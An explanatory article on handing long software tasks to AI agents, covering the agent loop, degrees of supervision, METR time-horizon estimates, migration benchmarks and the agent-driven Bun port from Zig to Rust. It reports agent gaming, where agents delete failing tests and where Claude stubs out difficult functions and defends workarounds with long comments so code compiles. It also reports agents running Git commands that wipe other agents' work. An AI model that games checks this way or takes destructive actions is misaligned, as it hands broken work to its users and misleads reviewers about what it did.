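# Delegating long tasks to AI agents and trusting them to work unsupervised

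## What does it mean to hand a long task to an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as running commands and editing files, in a loop to reach a goal. When asked for a program, a chatbot returns text that a person must then copy, run and correct, while an agent writes the files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. Programmers took up agents first, and the best-known agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are programming tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own usage data, found that software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public interface for developers.

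By 2026 people were giving AI agents jobs that would take a programmer weeks, letting them work unsupervised, and coming back for the result. How much trust that takes depends on what "long" and "unsupervised" mean, and people use both words for quite different things.

### The agent loop

A language model only turns text into more text. It cannot open a file or run a command, so a surrounding program, called the harness, does this for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how this works in Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's working folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for a specific action, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries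 out the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This loop repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call.

A turn is the work an agent does from when it starts until it finishes or asks something, or until the user interrupts it. A turn can include one tool call or hundreds, and no step requires a human. An agent pauses for approval only when the harness holds the model's request until someone approves it, and changing a setting removes that pause.

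A long task can fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, because each call includes everything that came before. The harness then replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic's user guide *How Claude Code works* warns that instructions from early in the conversation can get lost at this point, and it advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file that loads with every session. If a user types "leave the billing code alone" at nine in the morning, the model may no longer have that instruction at noon. An agent can also save room by starting subagents, other agents that each do part of the task in their own context. The main agent then works from a summary of what each subagent did.

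### One small request, from prompt to merge

Suppose a web shop's program produces invoices using a library, a package of ready-made code that other people maintain. A developer at the shop wants to upgrade to the library's new version. The program is in a repository, the folder that holds all its files and the history of every change. The developer starts an agent there and types, "Upgrade the invoice library to version 5, and make sure all the tests still pass." Writing the request is the developer's first and easiest chance to steer the agent. The developer can use it to put parts of the program off limits and define what "finished" means.

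The agent searches the repository for files that use the library, then reads them along with the release notes. It finds that version 5 renames one function and removes another. If the developer asked for a plan before any edits, they have a second chance to step in here. In TechTarget's *Software development in 2026*, a hands-on test, the writer told an agent to draft a requirements document for a small football-statistics app and then wait. Once the writer approved it, the agent built the app in under a minute.

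The agent may also ask a question, such as which of the dropped function's two possible replacements the shop wants. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice like this.

Once it has the answer, the agent changes the version number and asks to run a command that downloads the new library. Depending on the settings, the developer may see a permission prompt, a request to approve this one action before the agent takes it. The agent then runs the test suite, the automatic tests that the program must pass. Four tests fail. The agent reads the errors, finds the old function name in three files, edits them and runs the tests again. Throughout, the developer can stop the agent with a key press or type a correction, which Claude Code passes to the model as soon as the running command ends.

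Now every test passes and the agent reports that it is done. The developer can read the changed lines, print an invoice to check it, or ask for something different. Claude Code also keeps snapshots of the files it edits, so the developer can restore earlier versions. The snapshots cover only those files, so they could not undo an email if the agent had sent a trial invoice to a real customer.

The last step is the pull request, a proposed set of code changes. A colleague reviews it and either merges it into the main version of the program or sends it back. Some weeks later, a customer in Norway complains that the tax line has vanished from the invoices. Programmers call this a regression, which means that something worked before a change and fails after it. No test covered the tax line. A person had seven chances to step in on a change of perhaps a dozen lines of code, and the fault still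 got through.

### Three meanings of "long"

A long task can mean one that would take a skilled person a long time, one that keeps the agent running for a long time, or one that requires the agent to take many actions. These measures can easily differ for the same task. The research group Epoch AI developed the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. A model must rebuild an entire program without access to its source code, and the copy must produce the same output as the original. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, and passed all but one of 2,001 tests. (The original is open source, so the model may have seen its code in training, as Epoch AI acknowledges.) The model took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. At 40 hours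 a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or roughly 6 to 49 times the agent's running time. The wide range also shows how rough estimates of human time are for jobs of this size.

Running time can mislead in the other direction, since an agent may work for weeks either because the job is big or because the agent is stuck. Another MirrorCode run, on one of the largest tasks in the benchmark, lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. But every model failed on the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

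The number of actions in a task doesn't track how long it takes, either for an agent or for a person. A single command can start a simulation that runs all night, while renaming a function across 400 files might take hundreds of actions and a few minutes. Agents also need fewer actions than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents work at several times human speed on the tasks they complete, largely because they often write in one go what a person writes in several attempts, and look up less.

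The right measure depends on the question. Human time tracks how hard a job is, and METR uses it for its best-known statistic, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a ten-hour time horizon does not necessarily run for ten hours, and might well finish a ten-hour task in two. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task, because a thousand people could share them out. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

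Running time matters because it is how long the user can be away. The number of actions determines how much time close supervision would take. If a person spends ten seconds approving each action in a run of 500, the approvals alone take about 83 minutes. More actions also mean more chances for an accident. If each action carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of doing damage, a run of 500 actions would have about a 39% chance of doing damage at least once.

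### Four degrees of supervision

Supervision is closest when a person approves each action. Anthropic's Claude Code works this way in Manual mode, stopping for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. But the person sees only one step at a time, and a bad plan can consist entirely of steps that look harmless.

A looser arrangement lets the agent act without asking while the person watches and interrupts when needed. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code move towards this, approving fewer actions individually and interrupting more often. Watching helps catch mistakes that unfold slowly, such as a wrong approach to a problem, but it does little to stop the agent from deleting a folder, because the folder is gone before anyone has read the line that reports it.

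The person can also leave the agent to work and review only the result. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and its engineers find finished pull requests in the morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement that features satisfied customers. A careful reviewer can find faults in the code, but won't see that the agent sent a password to an outside server while working, because that leaves no trace in the proposed changes.

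At the far end, the agent's work takes effect without anyone reviewing it. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by the software engineer Osmani (2026), describes six levels, the highest of which comes close to this. A manager agent starts when a new task arrives, sends out worker agents, checks their work, and calls on a human only under conditions set in advance. Osmani calls this "management by exception". The human sees only what the system flags, so a fault that the manager agent misses may go unnoticed.

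A product's settings are a poor guide to which of these is going on, because they determine how often the agent asks for approval but not how closely anyone checks its work. In bypass mode, where the agent asks for approval of almost nothing, the user may still read every changed line before merging. A user in Manual mode who clicks yes to everything has effectively reviewed nothing. Claude Code now normally starts with an automatic approver, a separate model that allows or blocks each of the agent's actions in place of the user. Using it doesn't determine whether a person watches the run or reads the result.

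In reports about agents, "unsupervised" often means that someone watched without stepping in or checked the result at the end. Anthropic measures how long Claude Code works without human involvement by timing turns in interactive sessions, where the user may well be at the screen. Nuro's overnight agents work alone, but people review what they deliver. Even the 19-day MirrorCode run took place in a sealed environment without internet access, with hidden tests set up to grade the program. Anthropic also cautions that an agent that looks fully autonomous in its developer data may have a human reviewer at a later stage that the company can't see.

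### From code completion to overnight runs

In 2021 the code-hosting company GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion. The chatbots that followed from late 2022 could write whole functions, but a person still had to copy the code over and run it. Agents that work directly in a programmer's own files spread in 2025, when OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex. Many of the most sophisticated agents still followed a single conversation, and Claude Code by default asked for permission before every file write and command. Anthropic conceded in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that nobody could start a large task on those terms and walk away. In August 2026 it made automatic approval the default for individual and team subscribers. By then some programmers were running many agents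 at once, and Osmani thought that a few might have hundreds or thousands. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of a little over two hours, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

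## How long a task can an agent finish on its own?

In November 2026 METR estimated that the best public models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. In March 2025 the best figure was about one hour. These estimates, called time horizons, depend heavily on which tasks METR chose and how it timed people on them. Few people would let an agent work unsupervised on tasks it fails about half the time.

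### How METR gets the number

METR writes software tasks that range from looking up a fact to training a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the answer as a pass or a fail. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR estimated the time people need for each of the 228 tasks it was using in early 2026. METR recruited software engineers, typically collected about four timed attempts per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours, while the ordinary average is five, so one very slow engineer raises the geometric mean less.) For the 29% of tasks that had no valid timing, for instance because too few people succeeded, METR used an expert's estimate.

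A model then attempts each task several times, with the same instructions and the same scoring program. How long the model takes doesn't count. METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of completing it. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α reflects how capable the model is overall, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the time horizon T is

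T = 2^(α/β)

With t in minutes, a model with α = 3 and β = 0.5 would have a time horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%. METR leads with 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate reliably.

That 50% is an average over many tasks, not necessarily the chance of success on each one. A model might pass every run of half the one-hour tasks and fail every run of the other half. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model allows for repeated runs of one AI on one task to succeed or fail together. To the extent that they do, restarting the agent on a task it has failed will help less than it would if the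 runs were independent.

### From one hour to 27

METR's first paper on time horizons, published in March 2025, found that they had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and found the same long-run pace, a doubling every 196 days, when it combined the new estimates with the old ones for the earliest models. But recent progress was already faster. In mid-January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

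By November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models could finish tasks of up to 27 hours, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, the length would have risen from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours around the end of 2027.

Comparing the two end points would give a little over four months, not 3.6, because METR had to change the tasks in between. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less, and even the larger set was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. When a model passes nearly everything, METR has few failures to fit a curve to, and the point where success would drop to 50% lies beyond most of the tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval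 for that point ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that METR had few very long tasks and had more often guessed how long those would take humans.

Small statistical choices also start to matter at that point. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake with regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Fixing it cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

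The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, and METR's November update includes some that should take people far longer than any in the original set. But timing people on such tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* works through the cost of having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. This would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. Estimating the times is cheaper, but then the scale for the longest tasks depends on someone's judgment of how long they would take.

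METR also added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A program can't determine whether a test design is useful, so a person has to read it, which makes progress slow and expensive to measure. Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't show how long an agent can be relied on for work that needs judgement, such as choosing a research direction.

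*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between engineers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The reanalysis could not rule out that stronger engineers worked on METR's harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and affect the trend too.

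The evidence that the time horizon is growing fast is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hours. Equal multiples of time also don't represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI models and compared that with how long it took people. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that took people about 2 minutes and those that took 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain.

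### Why half the time is not enough

People can get a lot out of an agent that fails half its long tasks if they watch it work, because they can see it going wrong and correct it. Someone who leaves it running overnight can't correct it, and may not know in the morning which tasks failed. Marcus makes this complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* about the excitement over METR's chart in May 2026, pointing out that a model that had nearly exhausted METR's tasks at 50% success still had plenty of room to improve at 80%, and even more at 95%.

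METR has published horizons at 80%, but 95% or 99% would be much harder to measure. Telling a 99% success rate from a 97% one takes hundreds of runs, and a few tasks with faulty scoring programs could swamp the difference. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a way to estimate these higher levels from the 50% horizon. Ord supposes that a task is a long chain of smaller ones, that failing any link fails the whole, and that the agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human working time. The chance of success then decays as a radioactive substance does, and the time horizon is its half-life:

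success = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If T is 27 hours, an agent would complete a 27-hour task half the time and a 54-hour task a quarter of the time. It would complete an eight-hour task about 81% of the time, so it would fail at nearly one in five tasks that are a day's work.

The formula can be rearranged to give the longest task someone can delegate at a chosen level of reliability. With a 27-hour horizon, a 90% chance of success requires a task of no more than about 4.1 hours, and a 99% chance requires no more than about 23 minutes. METR's own curve doesn't allow longer tasks at these levels. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it roughly was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's formula reduces to success = T / (T + t). The table compares the two formulas for the same 27-hour horizon. Newer models may have a steeper or flatter curve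 than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so the right-hand column is only an illustration.

| Success rate required | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, METR's curve with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 16 minutes |

These limits rise as models improve. If the horizons double every 3.6 months and the failure rate is constant throughout a task, the 90% horizon would reach 27 hours about ten months after the 50% horizon did, and the 99% horizon about 22 months after. In 2025, using the slower trend, Ord estimated the delay for the 99% horizon at about four years.

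### Do agents really fail at a constant rate?

Ord presented the exponential model as a rough regularity in METR's 2025 data. Its curve fitted the results for six AI models about as well as METR's logistic curve, better for some and worse for others, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord did not test the fit formally and asked others to do so.

Even then, people didn't fit the pattern. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes. But the group may also have mixed strong engineers with weaker ones. Ord points out that even if each engineer failed at a constant rate, the group's success rate would fall more slowly than a constant rate predicts, because mostly the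 strong engineers would still succeed on the longest tasks.

Newer results fit the model less well. If an agent succeeds on 95% of two-minute tasks and its failure rate is constant, it should succeed on only about 46% of half-hour tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks became hardly more difficult for AI models as their length increased from 2 to 30 minutes.

Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people at the company delegated to them in October 2026, and on 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. Under Ord's rule, doubling the length should have cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%. The simplified version of METR's curve would give about 30%, which is closer to the actual 35%. But researchers choose what to delegate, and they may hand over an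 eight-hour job only when they already think the agent can do it.

Other experiments suggest that an agent's failure rate rises as it works. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites tests in which models that did not reason before answering made more errors per step after they had already made some. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 stayed fairly steady up to its hundredth turn. The paper also warns that asking a model to reconsider its answers can lead it to replace correct ones with wrong ones, so telling an agent to double-check everything won't reliably fix the problem.

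The weakest part of Ord's model is probably the assumption that one failed step makes the whole task fail. An agent that can run tests finds many of its mistakes within minutes and fixes them. In the MirrorCode run described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 passed almost every test on a job that Epoch AI thought would take an engineer between 80 and 680 hours. Even with a 27-hour half-life, a constant failure rate would give the 80-hour version of that task a 13% chance of success and the 680-hour version about one chance in 38 million. Opus 4.7 may have seen the original code in training, and every model failed on the largest MirrorCode programs, but a formula that is off by that much has left out something important. The constant-rate model still looks like a sensible planning assumption for tasks with little feedback along the way, but length alone is a poor guide to an agent's chance of success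 when a task has thorough tests.

OpenAI's figures also raise a larger doubt about the 27-hour figure. If agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on that work was probably about two or three hours. Naam argues from similar data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart and the forecasts that extend it greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted.

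METR has openly listed the ways its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes the list in *Against the METR graph*: a program can score all the tasks, none involves dealing with other agents, few require economy with a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. As a verdict on the measurement itself, that goes too far, because a task with complete instructions and an automatic check, though unusual in an office, is close to what a careful person sets up before leaving an agent alone. Moving a well-tested program to a new version of its language, for example, is rather like METR's tasks. Someone who asks for "a better onboarding flow" is much nearer to the situation of OpenAI's researchers, and should expect a horizon of hours at best.

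### Work that passes and work that someone would accept

A scoring program checks what the code does, but a project's maintainers also care how it is written, because they will have to work with it for years. In the earlier web shop example, version 5 of the invoice library removed a function that the shop used. An agent could copy the function's old source code into the shop's own program, and all the tests would pass. A sensible colleague would still send the pull request back, because the shop would then have to maintain someone else's abandoned code, and the next upgrade would be harder.

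Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around that colleague's decision. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent gets a copy of a real open-source repository and one issue to fix, and works on it alone in a sealed environment. The graders then run tests that the agent hasn't seen and apply a checklist written by the project's maintainers. They check whether the fix works, whether it breaks anything else, whether the code builds cleanly, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions. Some checklist items are blockers, which means that failing one is enough to rule out a merge. Each model makes five runs, which reduces the effect of luck.

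Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, the second version of its benchmark, in October 2026. The following month, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 49.1%, the best result in the company's own comparison. OpenAI included the benchmark in the charts for its GPT-6.2 models, released in late November. TheZvi's blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* found that the two companies' top scores were similar in most of those charts, though OpenAI's models cost much less to run at any given score. Neither company therefore seems likely to have a large lead on FrontierCode 2.0.

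A score near 50% here and a 27-hour horizon at 50% success measure different things and shouldn't be averaged, but they are consistent. Agents can now get very long, well-specified jobs to pass their tests, but on shorter jobs in real projects they still often produce changes that a maintainer would want redone. Benchmarks of single issues may also miss problems that appear only on bigger jobs. TheZvi quotes the media and software company Every, whose staff tried GPT-6.2 Astra on their everyday work and found that in coding "it stopped too soon on end-to-end builds". That is a serious fault in an agent left to work overnight, even if all the code it wrote was good.

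### Benchmarks for whole migrations

A few benchmarks test whether an agent can migrate a whole repository, which METR's tasks and FrontierCode's single issues don't test directly. Migration means moving existing software to another language, library version or platform while keeping its behaviour. MigrationBench, which Amazon researchers released in 2025, contains 5,102 open-source projects written for Java 8, a 2014 version of the language. The researchers also selected 300 of these for their difficulty. In a minimal migration, the project must build and pass its existing tests under a newer version such as Java 17. A maximal migration must also update its libraries to their latest major versions. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers' system completed 62% of the 300 at the minimal level and about 27% at the maximal level. Upgrading the libraries was evidently harder than changing the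 language version. Each upgraded library can rename or remove functions, as the invoice library did, and one project may use dozens of libraries.

Existing tests are a convenient way to check a migration, but an agent can easily cheat by deleting or disabling the ones that fail. FreshBrew, another 2025 benchmark of Java upgrades, addresses this by choosing projects whose tests cover much of the code and checking how much they still cover afterwards. Its best performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, moved 52.3% of the projects to Java 17.

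Those scores come from models that were more than a year old by the end of 2026, and agents have since improved so much that the percentages are a poor guide to what current ones can do. The test designs are less dated, but they leave out a good deal, since an upgrade within Java keeps most of the code, while a translation into another language replaces every line. In either case the agent must also get the new compiler, build tools and libraries to work together, because it cannot find out what it has broken until the program runs.

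## How do agents carry out a large code migration?

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to move Bun, a program of 535,496 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. As many as 64 agents worked at once on small pieces of the program, while other agents looked for faults in each piece. Error messages and failing tests showed what remained to be done. Sumner designed this process, watched it run and changed the instructions when it went wrong.

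*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the port. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes both the model and the agent that did the work. Bun is open source, so outsiders can inspect the code, tests and change history. They can't check the token counts behind the cost, and the comparison with human engineers is Sumner's own estimate.

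### Why Bun moved to Rust

Bun is a JavaScript runtime, a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. People download it about 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves once the program has finished with it. Releasing memory too early can crash the program, and forgetting to release it makes the program use more and more memory as it runs. JavaScript releases memory automatically, and Bun has to combine the two systems, which makes mistakes easy. Its developers kept fixing the resulting crashes and leaks one at a time.

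Rust catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can execute, and Rust's compiler rejects most code that would use memory after releasing it. Rust also releases memory automatically when the part of the program that owns it finishes. (Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects to the quality of Bun's code.)

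Sumner had ruled out rewriting Bun by hand because it would have stopped all other work on the project for about a year. The plan was to stay with Zig and adopt stricter rules for handling memory. Then Sumner set aside a week to see whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, could do the rewrite, but did not expect it to work. On 5 May, with the work under way, Sumner was still telling critics there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", according to heise's *AI Porting*.

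Sumner made two early decisions that shaped the port. The first was to port the whole program at once, because a program that is half Zig and half Rust needs temporary code to join the halves. GitHub Next's migration assistant, *Crane*, instead works in small verified steps with humans in control. Sumner's second decision was to keep the old structure, file for file, even where a Rust programmer would have written something neater, and to leave any tidying until after the release. That way the team would still recognise its own program, and a reviewer could compare each new file with the old one and treat any difference in behaviour as a mistake.

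### Settling the rules before writing any code

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. Gergely quotes some of its roughly 600 lines in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* One rule bans Rust's standard tools for reading files and using the network, because Bun has its own. Under another, if Rust's compiler rejects a direct translation because two parts of the code could change the same data at once, the agent must rearrange the code and leave a note explaining why. It must not use an unchecked pointer just to make the code compile.

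Without shared rules, each agent makes its own reasonable choices and the pieces don't fit together. A programmer who blogs as vjeux ran into this when porting a Pokémon program to Rust. Claude produced thousands of lines that compiled, but two files defined a Pokémon's "move" differently, so they worked separately and failed when combined.

The guide couldn't specify how long each piece of memory should last. Rust's compiler often needs this information, called a lifetime, while in Zig the programmer has to remember it. For example, if a record of a network connection points to the server that accepted it, the Rust version must specify whether the connection owns the server's memory or only borrows it. Sumner had agents trace how the code used every field of every such record in the program. For each field with a complicated history, they proposed a lifetime, and two other agents tried to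 find fault with the proposal. The result went into a table for later agents to consult. More agents then checked the guide and the table against each other for contradictions, and Sumner read over both.

The next step was a trial on 3 of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. One agent translated each file, two more checked that the Rust code behaved like the original and followed the rules, and a fourth made corrections. In its guide to large migrations, Anthropic (2026) describes a further comparison in which one agent translated three files by the rules, another translated them as a senior Rust engineer would, and a third used the differences to write new rules. The comparison exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through all 1,448 files. Anthropic recommends throwing the trial translations away, since their only purpose is to test the rules.

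### One implementer, two reviewers and a fixer

Sumner ran the port through about 50 dynamic workflows. A dynamic workflow is a script that starts and coordinates many subagents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that Claude writes the script for the task. Unlike a long conversation, a script keeps track of progress however long the work takes, because the list of jobs and the order of steps are stored outside any agent's context.

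Most of the workflows repeated the same loop. One agent, the implementer, did a job from a list. Two reviewers then looked for reasons why the work was wrong, and a fixer applied their corrections. The reviewing step is called adversarial review, in which a second model in a separate context tries to find faults in the first one's work. Sumner's reviewers saw the proposed changes but none of the implementer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner separated the roles for the same reason that companies don't let programmers approve their own code. People who have just written something usually want to see it accepted, and Sumner found the same tendency in Claude.

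Sumner gives an example of a bug the reviewers caught. Some new code passed a block of memory to libuv, a C library, so that libuv could close a connection. Libuv closes the connection a moment later, but Rust released the block as soon as that stretch of code ended. Libuv would then have used memory that had already been released, and released it a second time. The code looked plausible, and it compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library will do with memory. A reviewer working only from the changed lines spotted the problem, and the corrected version left libuv to release the block.

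When something went wrong, Sumner's policy was to fix the process that had produced the code rather than the code itself. If a misunderstanding affects one file in ten, repairing it by hand means finding and editing about 145 files, and the agents will make the same mistake in the next file they write. Anthropic advises adding a sentence to the rules and having the agents redo the affected files. Someone or something must first notice that the mistake keeps recurring, and in the Bun port that was often Sumner.

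Each stage also had a list of jobs that a program could produce, so no person had to decide what each agent should do next. The table shows the main lists, with Gergely's rough timings.

| Stage | Jobs on the list | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the program | 1,448 Zig files | 2 days |
| Make it compile | About 16,000 compiler errors | 12 hours |
| Make the tests run on one machine | Crashes, then failing test files | 2 days |
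| Pass the tests on all six platforms | Failing test files | 3 days |

### Agents undoing each other's work

The full translation went wrong after about two minutes because the agents were sharing one working folder. They were using Git, which records changes to a program's files. One agent ran a command that sets aside all unsaved changes, including other agents' work, and another ran the command that brings them back. A third command then discarded unsaved changes altogether. These commands are ordinary for a programmer working alone, but here they disrupted the other agents' work.

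The usual remedy is to give each agent its own copy of the folder, but dozens of copies of Bun's repository would have filled the disk. Instead, Sumner had Claude edit the workflow to forbid every Git command except committing a specific file, which saves it to the shared history. The new instructions also banned slow commands, including Rust's compiler. This worked but was too slow, so Sumner split the job across four copies of the folder with 16 agents in each.

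At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz analysed the public record of 6,755 commits and found that half came within nine seconds of the previous one, far too quickly for anyone to have built the program in between. Two reviewers had checked every line of the first translation, but none of it ran yet. Sumner was prepared for this, because most files depend on others and couldn't work until those existed too.

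The rented computer also caused delays. Sumner had forgotten to raise a limit on how fast it could read and write its disk, so one agent's slow text search could freeze all the other agents for minutes.

### 16,000 errors and a shortcut

Zig had compiled Bun as a single unit. To make the Rust version compile faster, Sumner wanted to divide it into about 100 crates, which are units that Rust compiles separately. Two crates can't depend on each other, but Bun's code had many circular dependencies. Sumner had tried to untangle them before the port started, but not thoroughly enough. One workflow now worked out where the entangled code should go, and another moved it.

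Once the circles were broken, the compiler could report the remaining errors, about 16,000 in all. For each crate, the workflow ran the compiler's check once and saved the errors to a file, grouped by the part of the code they came from. Agents fixed them, reviewers checked the fixes and a fixer made corrections. The agents could not run the check themselves because that would have slowed everyone down. Gergely reports that the agents worked through these errors between midnight and 11:30 in the morning while Sumner and the team got some sleep.

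Some of this progress wasn't real, because Claude had taken the instruction to get every crate to compile as permission to replace difficult functions with stubs, which are empty stand-ins. In the invoice program, for example, a stub could replace the function that calculates tax with one that always returns zero. The program would compile, but its invoices would leave out the tax. In the Pokémon port, vjeux found that Claude had also "simplified" anything remotely complicated. Both shortcuts are similar to deleting failing tests, the form of cheating that FreshBrew guards against.

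Sumner also noticed that the agents were writing suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds. So the reviewers were told to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it and have the code fixed instead. They could spot a long comment even if they couldn't tell whether the workaround was safe. Within a few hours, the stubs and long comments stopped appearing. But at least one temporary value survived until the merge and caused one of the 19 regressions that users and developers later found.

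### From a version number to six platforms

The first goal for the compiled program was to print its own version number, but it crashed immediately. Quick checks like this, which only show whether a program starts and does the basics, are called smoke tests. A workflow went through Bun's commands one by one, saved the details of each crash, and assigned agents to fix it. Once the command that runs tests worked, the agents could start on Bun's real test suite.

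Bun's developers had written those tests in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, and the tests check Bun's behavior from the outside, so the same suite could test both the Zig and Rust versions. Willison (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, a commentary on Sumner's account, calls this a crucial enabling factor. If the tests had been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and a mistake in a translated test could have hidden a mistake in the program.

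The workflow ran about 100 test files at a time, chosen at random and divided among the four folders. Some tests were dangerous to run in such numbers because they opened every network connection the machine allowed, wrote gigabytes to disk, or started about 10,000 processes. Asking the agents to be careful wasn't enough, so Sumner used operating system features to limit the tests' memory and processor time. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

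Next, the port had to pass the full test suite on Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two kinds of processor. A separate group of machines ran the suite on all six combinations every time the agents submitted a new version. At first, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 failed, and a day and a half after that everything passed on Linux. Windows took almost a day longer. After that, tidying the code kept breaking tests that had passed. The version Sumner merged passed on all six platforms just after midnight on 14 May.

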